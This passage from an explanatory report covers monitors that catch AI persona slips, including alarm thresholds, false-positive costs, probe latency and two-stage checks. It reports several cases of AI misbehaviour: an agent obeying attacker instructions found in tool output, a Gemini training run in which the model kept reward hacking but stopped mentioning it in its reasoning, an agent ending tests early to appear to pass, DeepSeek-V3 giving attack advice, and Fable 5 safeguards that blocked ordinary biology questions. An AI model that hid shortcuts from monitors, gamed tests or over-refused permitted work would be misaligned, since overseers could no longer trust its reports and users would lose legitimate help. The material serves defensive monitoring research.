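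Drift also varies by model, and newer models aren't necessarily steadier. In a September 2026 extension covering ten sessions, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points on average, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. These scores mostly reflect how a model talks about itself, so they don't show which model would be safest with a distressed user.

A human reviewer can judge things that are hard to put into a reminder, such as whether someone is in danger. But human review is slow and expensive, and the small OpenAI team that reviewed troubling ChatGPT conversations could not keep up. An operator that relies on it also needs an immediate measure, such as pausing the model's replies, while the user waits for a reviewer.

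## Setting an alarm threshold and the cost of false positives

Any response to a false alarm does some harm, such as wasting a reviewer's time on an ordinary conversation or cutting off a good reply halfway through. The operator controls how often this happens by choosing the threshold. But slips are probably rare in most services, and when slips are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is accurate.

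### Rare slips, common false alarms

A hypothetical service handles a million conversations a month, and 100 of them contain a slip. Its monitor flags 72% of the conversations that contain a slip and 1% of those that don't, which is its false-positive rate.

| | Conversations | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With a slip | 100 | 72% | 72 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 1% | 9,999 |

Only 72 of the 10,071 alarms are real, or about one in 140. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing a month's worth would take about 840 hours, which is full-time work for five people.

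In general, if slips make up a share *s* of conversations, and the monitor has a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

*sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

When *s* is tiny, improving detection barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Perfect detection would add 28 real alarms to the 72 and leave all 9,999 false ones. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.007%.

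Where slips are common, a much smaller share of alarms are false. If the service received only requests of the kind that produced invented documents 75% of the time during the Claude Opus 5 glitch, more than 99% of this monitor's alarms would be real. An operator who knows which inputs cause slips can therefore use a lower threshold for those inputs than for everything else.

Whether 139 false alarms per detected slip is too many depends on what each alarm triggers. A short reminder to the model adds a few dozen tokens that most users would never notice. Cutting off a reply is much worse for the user, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for the reminder and a much higher one for stopping the reply. An alarm is useless at any threshold if it triggers no response. Better detection alone would not have helped Allan Brooks, because nobody was acting on such flags during his conversation.

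### Repeated checks on one conversation

A monitor that runs during generation checks the same conversation many times. If each check of a normal conversation has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, this grows quickly:

| Checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---:|---:|
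| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Keeping the total at 5% over ten independent checks would require a rate of about 0.5% per check.

Checks on the same conversation are rarely independent, because neighbouring stretches share a topic and a style. If a detector runs ten checks per conversation, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the share of normal conversations that raise a false alarm can range from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if their false alarms never coincide. The operator therefore has to measure the rate per conversation directly. A simple way is to record the highest score in each normal conversation and use those scores to choose the threshold.

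Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, took a similar approach with a probe for detecting cyberattacks from the activations of Beam, a Reflection AI model. The probe scores every token. They set its thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would trigger any alarm, because a single false alarm can interrupt a whole session.

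Skipping checks that cannot reveal a slip also helps, as Nautilus Compass does by filtering out automated messages.

### Fixing a threshold before the test

Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud studied how well probe scores work as alarms once someone has to commit to a threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used four settings. None of them concerns loss of the assistant persona, but a slip monitor would have to go through the same steps. The monitors had to predict:

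- whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation
- whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before it has written anything
- whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an attacker's instruction that it has just read in a tool's output
- whether an agent using customer-management software in a browser will fail its task

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor based on the visible text, one based on activations and one based on both. Gao trained the monitors on one part of the data and used another to choose thresholds for false-positive limits of 5% and 10%, then applied these thresholds unchanged to the test data. The target was to detect at least 80% of real cases at both limits.

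To accept a threshold, Gao required 95% confidence that its true false-positive rate was within the limit. This takes a minimum number of normal cases. The most cautious choice is to put the threshold at the highest score among *m* normal cases. That threshold is too low only if all *m* cases happened to score below the level that the top 5% of normal cases exceed. Each case does so with a probability of 0.95, so the chance that they all do is 0.95ᵐ. For 58 cases this is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.8%, so the operator needs at least 59. Stricter limits need many more:

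| False-positive limit | Normal cases needed |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The cases have to be independent, so 59 replies from one long conversation count as one case. They also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on.

The minimum sample makes a threshold possible but doesn't guarantee a useful one, because the highest normal score may be higher than the scores of most slips. A larger sample allows a lower threshold with the same confidence. At the 5% limit, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score with 100 normal cases and at the twelfth-highest with 372.

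For the invented service, certifying a false-positive rate low enough that half of the alarms are real would take about 42,000 normal conversations. A random sample of that size would probably contain about four slips. If those slips scored highest, as they should, they would raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss other slips. Someone would have to read the top-scoring conversations and remove the slips before setting the threshold.

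### High AUROCs and weak alarms

These are the results for Gao's combined monitors, along with one activation monitor that averages over the whole request:

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
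| Attacker's instructions | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Attacker's instructions, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Failed browser tasks | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

No monitor reached the 80% target at either limit, but the first two are still useful. At the 5% limit, adding the activations to the text monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages and 11 points for refusals.

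Part of the shortfall on high-stakes messages comes from the small sample. With only 69 normal cases, Gao had to use their highest score as the threshold, which was much stricter than necessary and flagged 0.7% of normal messages when the limit allowed 5%. More data would probably help there, but it would help less with refusals. When Gao tried a looser 5% threshold without the 95% guarantee, the activation monitor's detection rate for refusals rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so many refusals must score no higher than ordinary requests.

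The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. This can happen because a strict threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring normal cases. If 8 of 100 normal cases score above every slip and the other 92 score below every slip, the AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5 normal cases misses every slip.

Another difference is that the 0.922 compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases, each of which Gao ran ten times. A case's normal score is the highest among its safe attempts, so one odd attempt can raise the threshold. With only one attempt per case, the text monitor detected 36% of real cases at the 5% limit, compared with 5% when using all ten, although only 14 real cases were left. With 38 cases, a result of zero is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Gao had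 planned for at least 40 cases and labels the test as having too little support.

The thresholds for the 10% limit failed in the other direction, flagging too many normal cases. On the attacker's instructions, the activation monitor that read only the last token flagged 18.7% of normal cases, and the combined monitor flagged 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had been of the same kind, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. The two sets used different tasks, which was apparently enough to make the threshold unreliable.

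For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 normal cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 that even a 10% limit requires. The monitor therefore raised no alarms. Gao points out that reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero would be misleading.

Gao also trained the refusal probe specifically for low false-positive rates. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% limit from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original, so the method isn't dependable yet, but the 10% result is a good reason not to choose between monitors by AUROC alone.

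A threshold can also be stricter than intended on new traffic. Alfano and colleagues set one to limit false positives to 5%. It flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in their main test, which included many security tasks, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. An operator could run another monitor to detect when the traffic has changed, but it will raise false alarms too. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), such monitors detected 91.5% of changes but also raised alarms on 5.6% of the control streams, where nothing had changed.

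### Legitimate conversations that look like slips

The closest evidence on which users a slip monitor would wrongly flag comes from computer security, where some harmless requests also closely resemble harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In tests, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. It flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and 11.5% of harmless conversations that seemed to be building up to an attack.

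For a slip monitor, the equivalent of the Equifax question is a request for a ghost story. Requested role-play would probably cause the most false alarms. Fiction would probably come second, and it can trigger monitors for either kind of slip. Emotional support and philosophy should mainly cause false alarms in monitors that use the Assistant Axis, while programming should mainly cause them in monitors that compare the chat model with its base model.

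An average false-positive rate can hide these differences. Suppose fiction, role-play, emotional support and philosophy make up 5% of a service's conversations, and its monitor wrongly flags 10% of them but only 0.5% of everything else. The overall rate is just under 1%, yet more than half of all false alarms come from that 5%. Someone who writes stories with the model 20 times a month would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm each month, if the alarms were independent.

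Gao found a small example of this. At the 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of normal cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack cases.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the user. A programmer loses some time, and a novelist can ask for the chapter again. Someone who has just told the model about a death may take a cut-off reply as a rejection, and may not want a stranger to review the conversation. The operator has to decide how much weight to give each of these harms.

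To set thresholds for detecting attacks, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 10 times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. This is reasonable for a service where most people never ask about security. But if a slip monitor used the same weights, most of its false alarms would fall on fiction writers and people looking for support.

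Separate thresholds for each kind of use would spread false positives more fairly, but each threshold needs its own set of normal cases. A service could also let users switch on a fiction mode, so the monitor wouldn't have to detect fiction from the conversation itself.

Silent corrections make false alarms harder to notice, and a user may still get a worse answer without knowing why. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards against use in developing frontier language models were at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the safeguards visible.

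### Figures from live services

AI companies already run classifiers and probes on live traffic, mostly to detect dangerous misuse. Their figures are evidence of what false-positive rates are achievable, but detecting misuse is easier in one respect than detecting that a model has left its assistant persona, because the company can list in advance the subjects it wants to block.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's system for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training and obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the false-positive rate cannot have been much higher. At 0.05% per query, a conversation with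 20 independent queries would have about a 1% chance of at least one flag.

Claude Fable 5 has broader safeguards, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its output. When a safeguard triggers, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported at launch in June 2026 that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

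Users in some fields fared much worse than that average suggests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A writer for Understanding AI triggered the switch to a weaker model by asking "What is protein?" According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

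These false alarms were partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A new classifier in July blocked a recently reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of attempts, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

A wide margin is easier to justify for biological weapons than for most persona slips. If a model answers an unfinished message with a story about a mapmaker, the user is confused but probably unharmed. The case for a wide margin is stronger when a coding agent invents orders from its user and carries them out, or when a model encourages someone's delusions.

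### Computing costs and delays

A probe needs very little computation because the chat model has already produced the activations it reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), reading the activations and applying a linear probe once before generation took less than 0.7 milliseconds on six models with up to 70 billion parameters.

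The delay in a busy service can be larger than these figures, because the software must also move activations and wait for scores. Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users, who received each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6% but required a quarter more GPUs.

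Other designs add less delay. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports an increase of under 0.5% in the time between tokens. If the probe also reads the prompt, the wait for the first token grows by 0.86% to 2.25%.

Checking text with a separate model takes longer than using a probe. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on a small Llama model with the common practice of first screening each prompt with another model. Even with the smallest screening model, the separate check took more than twice as long overall as the most elaborate probe. Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which were separate language models, increased computation by 23%.

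The operator can avoid most of the delay by running the monitor in the background, but the user may then see the slip before the alarm goes off. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live models, supports probes that can abort a request and probes that only observe from outside the main process. Background monitoring is probably good enough for gradual persona drift, where correcting the next reply may still be soon enough, but it is too late for an agent that acts on an invented instruction.

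### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

Two checks in sequence can remove most false alarms without running an expensive judge model on every conversation. Suppose the hypothetical service first uses a probe that forwards 90% of slips and 5% of normal conversations to the judge. The judge then flags 80% of the slips and 1% of the normal conversations it receives.

| | Slips | Normal conversations |
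|---|---:|---:|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Sent on by the probe | 90 | 49,995 |
| Flagged by the judge | 72 | 500 |

The detection rate is still 72%, but there are now 500 false alarms instead of 9,999, and about one alarm in eight is real. The judge reads only 5% of the traffic.

The result depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the same ghost stories mislead both the probe and the judge, and the judge flags 10% of the normal conversations it receives, the system raises about 5,000 false alarms. Pairing a probe with a text classifier should help. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards and found that a probe and a classifier agreed less closely than two classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

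Their system also makes the savings easy to calculate. If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first sends on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *ec*₂

An earlier version used a first classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10% of exchanges. Taking *c*₂ as 1, the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The newer version replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and sent on 5.5% of exchanges, for a total of about 0.055. The drop from 0.43 to 0.055 matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Together with other improvements, the change reduced the system's compute to about one-fortieth of what a single large classifier would use on every exchange.

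Kramár and colleagues used a slightly different arrangement, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt, although the margins of error were wide.

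For persona drift, sending every high-scoring conversation to the judge would be better, because a pirate persona that the operator or user requested may score as high as any real slip. The judge would need the operator's instructions and the full conversation to find that request.

The share of traffic sent on to the judge also affects how long users wait. In one test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), widening the range of scores that counted as uncertain raised the average delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. But narrowing that range too far causes more missed slips, because a slip that the first check lets through never reaches the judge. In the invented service, ten of the 28 missed slips are lost this way, and improving the judge would not recover them.

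## What monitors miss and whether a model could evade them

Some failures barely change what a monitor measures, so it misses them at any sensible threshold. A second monitor of the same kind will miss them too.

### Harm in the assistant's own voice

A persona monitor detects departures from the assistant persona, so it is not designed to flag harm the model does while still in that persona. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as a teenager. Over four turns, DeepSeek-V3 went from neutral answers to usable advice on long-range rifles for attacking a named politician, ending with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

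Here DeepSeek gave friendly help with a request it should have refused. It answered as its default character, so this wasn't a slip out of persona. DeepSeek wasn't unusual among the ten chatbots in the study, whose share of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity.

Lu and colleagues found that harmful answers rarely followed replies near the assistant end of the axis. This is only partly reassuring, because their tests did not include a gradual build-up like the one in the DeepSeek conversation. A normal persona reading doesn't mean a reply is safe, so an operator still needs a separate filter for harmful content.

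### Short slips and sudden slips

Averaging can hide a short slip, as in the earlier pooling example, especially in a long reply. Suppose the projection on the Assistant Axis averages 8.0 for normal tokens and 2.0 for tokens in a slip, and the alarm sounds when a reply's average falls below 7.0. The slip lasts 15 tokens, about as long as Claude's invented instruction to deploy an article in Dwyer's case.

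| Length of reply in tokens | Average projection | Alarm |
|---:|---:|---|
| 60 | 6.50 | Yes |
| 150 | 7.40 | No |
| 500 | 7.82 | No |
| 1,500 | 7.94 | No |

The slip lowers the average by 6 × 15 / *n*, where *n* is the reply's length in tokens, so the monitor misses it in any reply longer than 90 tokens. A moving average over 20 tokens would fall to 3.5 however long the reply was. This would help only if the slip changed the projection, which an invented user message might not do.

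The same thing happens on a larger scale when an operator averages over a conversation. If one reply in 20 is entirely out of character and all the replies are equally long, the average falls only from 8.0 to 7.7.

Sudden slips are a problem for monitors that look for a trend. When a model drifts gradually, its readings may fall over several replies, which gives the operator time to add a reminder. The Claude Opus 5 glitch often began with the first token of the first reply, so there were no earlier readings to compare. In such a case, an output monitor can at best raise an alarm within a few tokens. An earlier warning would require predicting the slip from the prompt.

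### A formula for predicting the switch

Two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, say they can make such predictions. Their formula received wide coverage after the journal *Patterns* published it in October 2026, including a Live Science article titled *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. The formula is meant to predict a switch from desirable to undesirable content, which is broader than a slip out of the assistant persona. An operator could in principle apply it to slips by defining assistant replies as desirable and anything else as undesirable.

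The formula uses three vectors. *b* is the average activation for six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and *d* is the average for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". *c* is the average activation over the conversation so far. If *c* · *d* is greater than *c* · *b*, the formula predicts that undesirable content will appear immediately.

Otherwise the model starts with desirable content, and the question is whether this will last. Attention gives each earlier item a weight that grows exponentially with its dot product with the latest item. After *n* desirable statements, the prompt has a weight proportional to e^(*b* · *c*) and each statement has one proportional to e^(*b* · *b*). The next statement is undesirable once the combined pull towards *d* is stronger than the pull towards *b*:

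e^(*b* · *c*) (*c* · *d* − *c* · *b*) + *n* e^(*b* · *b*) (*b* · *d* − *b* · *b*) > 0

Solving for *n* gives the tipping point:

*n*\* = [(*c* · *b* − *c* · *d*) / (*b* · *d* − *b* · *b*)] × e^(*b* · *c* − *b* · *b*)

With invented values of *c* · *b* = 0.5, *c* · *d* = 0.2, *b* · *b* = 0.6 and *b* · *d* = 0.7, *n*\* is 3 × e^(−0.1), or 2.7, so the model should make three desirable statements before it switches. If *b* · *d* is less than *b* · *b*, each desirable statement makes the next more likely to be desirable, and the model never switches.

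This calculation describes a single attention head, the case that Johnson and Huo started from in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). Real models have many heads in many layers, which the formula treats as one. The quantity *c* · (*d* − *b*) is a projection onto the difference between two averages, much like a projection onto a persona vector, so only the prediction of when the switch will happen is new.

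That prediction has been tested only narrowly. Johnson and Huo used seven base models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model three loaded questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula had to predict only whether the switch would be immediate or delayed. It was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 when two borderline cases are excluded.

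*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) compares this with a success rate of 50% from guessing, but most of the switches were immediate, so always guessing "immediate" would have been right more than half the time. In an earlier test on the six smaller models, the paper reports that the formula made 16 correct predictions out of 18, three more than the 13 from always guessing "immediate".

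The formula also gave little or no advance warning in most cases. Johnson and Huo let the model generate one token before making the prediction, so when the switch is immediate, the reply has already begun to go wrong by then. Software could still withhold the reply from the user. The formula could give earlier warning of delayed switches, but only a handful of cases tested that.

A more basic problem is that the prediction and the outcome in the main comparison are partly the same measurement. Johnson and Huo identified when a switch occurred by finding the first token at which *c* · *d* was at least as large as *c* · *b*, not by reading the text. The formula uses the same comparison to predict an immediate switch.

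As a separate check, Claude labeled the generated sentences. Its labels matched the activations in 16 of 18 cases on whether undesirable content appeared. But "undesirable" included off-topic and garbled sentences, which small base models often produce whether or not anything has tipped.

Johnson and Huo also claim support from commercial chatbots, but they had no access to those models' activations. They matched general features of the formula to published rates of harmful replies, and computed the dot products for eight of the published prompts on Pythia 12B instead of on the chatbots.

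Their largest test used 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The best predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of earlier content that was undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.04).

These figures are useful for monitoring persona drift because they suggest that a record of earlier alarms predicts the next reply better than the number of turns does. They also seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the latest message matters most, although the two studies measured different things. They are weak evidence for the formula, because a persistent topic might also explain the pattern, although Johnson and Huo argue that it can't. If some conversations were more delusional than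 others throughout, their whole history would predict the next reply better than one message could.

Nobody has yet shown that the formula predicts slips in a chat model. A test would need activations from a chat model, labels based on its text, and conversations in which nobody asked for another character. Completion slips would be especially hard to handle, because there is no obvious way to average an exam paper and a story about a mapmaker to get *d*. *c* would also respond slowly in long conversations, because a new 50-token reply makes up only 1% of a 5,000-token conversation.

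### Training against a monitored signal

The failures described so far are accidental. Models and attackers under pressure to evade a known monitor can also produce outputs or activations that it does not flag. Training can create this pressure unintentionally, as Google found while developing its Gemini models.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking, as in Meek and colleagues' experiment) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

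During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by words related to hacking, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who only counted those words would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so by the end a monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught at most 63.6% of them.

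In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from two runs. OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025. When it penalized suspicious reasoning, cheating became less common but continued, and the model stopped writing about it (Naru News, *An AI's "thinking" text*, 2026).

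Likewise, if a developer trains a model to score well on a persona monitor, better scores no longer show that the model slips less often. For example, models sometimes write the label "Human:" before an invented user message. Penalizing only the label might remove it but leave the invented messages, which would then be harder to detect. Similarly, a model trained to satisfy a flattery judge might avoid the phrases the judge recognizes but still agree with everything the user says.

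Other parts of the Google case apply less easily to completion slips. In that case, the model's reasoning is separate from its solution, so it can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it. In a completion slip, the unwanted text is usually the whole problem. Training that stops a model from answering questions with invented web pages therefore fixes that slip for the user, whatever remains inside the network.

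The incentives also differ. A successful shortcut earns a reward, so training can favour a model that keeps taking shortcuts but stops mentioning them. An invented web page normally earns nothing. When people enjoy the drifted character, persona drift is closer to the Google case, because training on their ratings could reward flattery while a monitor penalizes its most obvious signs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which a developer could use to look for this conflict.

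Google's figures concern written reasoning, so they don't show how quickly a probe or the Assistant Axis would become unreliable under similar pressure. They also don't show that a chat model hides slips from a monitor during an ordinary conversation, and no model appears to have tried to hide any of the recorded slips.

### Keeping monitors useful

The most direct defence is to keep the monitor's scores out of training. Google cites the shortcut case to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The developer then can't use one of its best detectors of bad behaviour to correct that behaviour directly. That drawback is usually worth accepting for a monitor that will run on live traffic, because the developer can find and fix the cause of a slip instead, as AuditBench did by correcting its training data.

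A rule against such training isn't enough, since the penalty in Google's run was an accident, so developers also have to check what inputs their reward systems receive. The signal can also leak in less obvious ways. For example, a developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms has selected for low scores without using a penalty. Keeping a second monitor out of both training and selection would give a fairer measure.

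Another defence is to combine monitors that read different things. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a programming agent. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. In one hack, the agent ended the tests early so that it seemed to pass. Naru News reports that GPT-4o detected this 95% of the time with the reasoning and 60% without it.

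Activation monitors and text monitors can also correct each other's errors. In Johnson and Huo's sentence check, both disagreements between the activations and Claude's labels involved negation. The activations for a sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" resembled those for the false claim that it is flat, while Claude, which read the text, labelled such sentences as correct. A text monitor could cancel that kind of false alarm.

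As with two-stage checks, combining monitors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each detect 70% of slips and flag 1% of normal conversations, and the operator acts if either one raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, together they detect 91% of slips and flag about 2% of normal conversations. If they always agree, the second adds nothing. Acting on either alarm produces more false alarms, but it can catch slips that one monitor misses, whereas a two-stage system loses every slip that its first check misses.

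A sensible way to detect slips might be to combine an activation monitor for drift with a check for stray role markers and invented user messages. Two activation monitors would be a poorer choice because activation directions taken from the default assistant may all change meaning when the persona changes.

Sheng and Lu's results are one reason to re-test a monitor after every model update. Another is that an update can change how well a model controls what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control of this kind, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Passing older tests is therefore limited evidence about a new model.

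Re-testing a monitor on a new model takes more than rerunning the old examples, because prompts that caused slips in the previous version may no longer work. Nicholls found this when the Opus 5 glitch became difficult to trigger. An operator can still test a text monitor by replaying the old transcripts. With an activation monitor, though, the new model would be reading text that another model wrote, and its activations might differ from those during a slip of its own. The operator would have to find new slips to measure the detection rate properly. The operator can re-measure the false-positive rate quickly each time, because normal conversations are much easier to collect.
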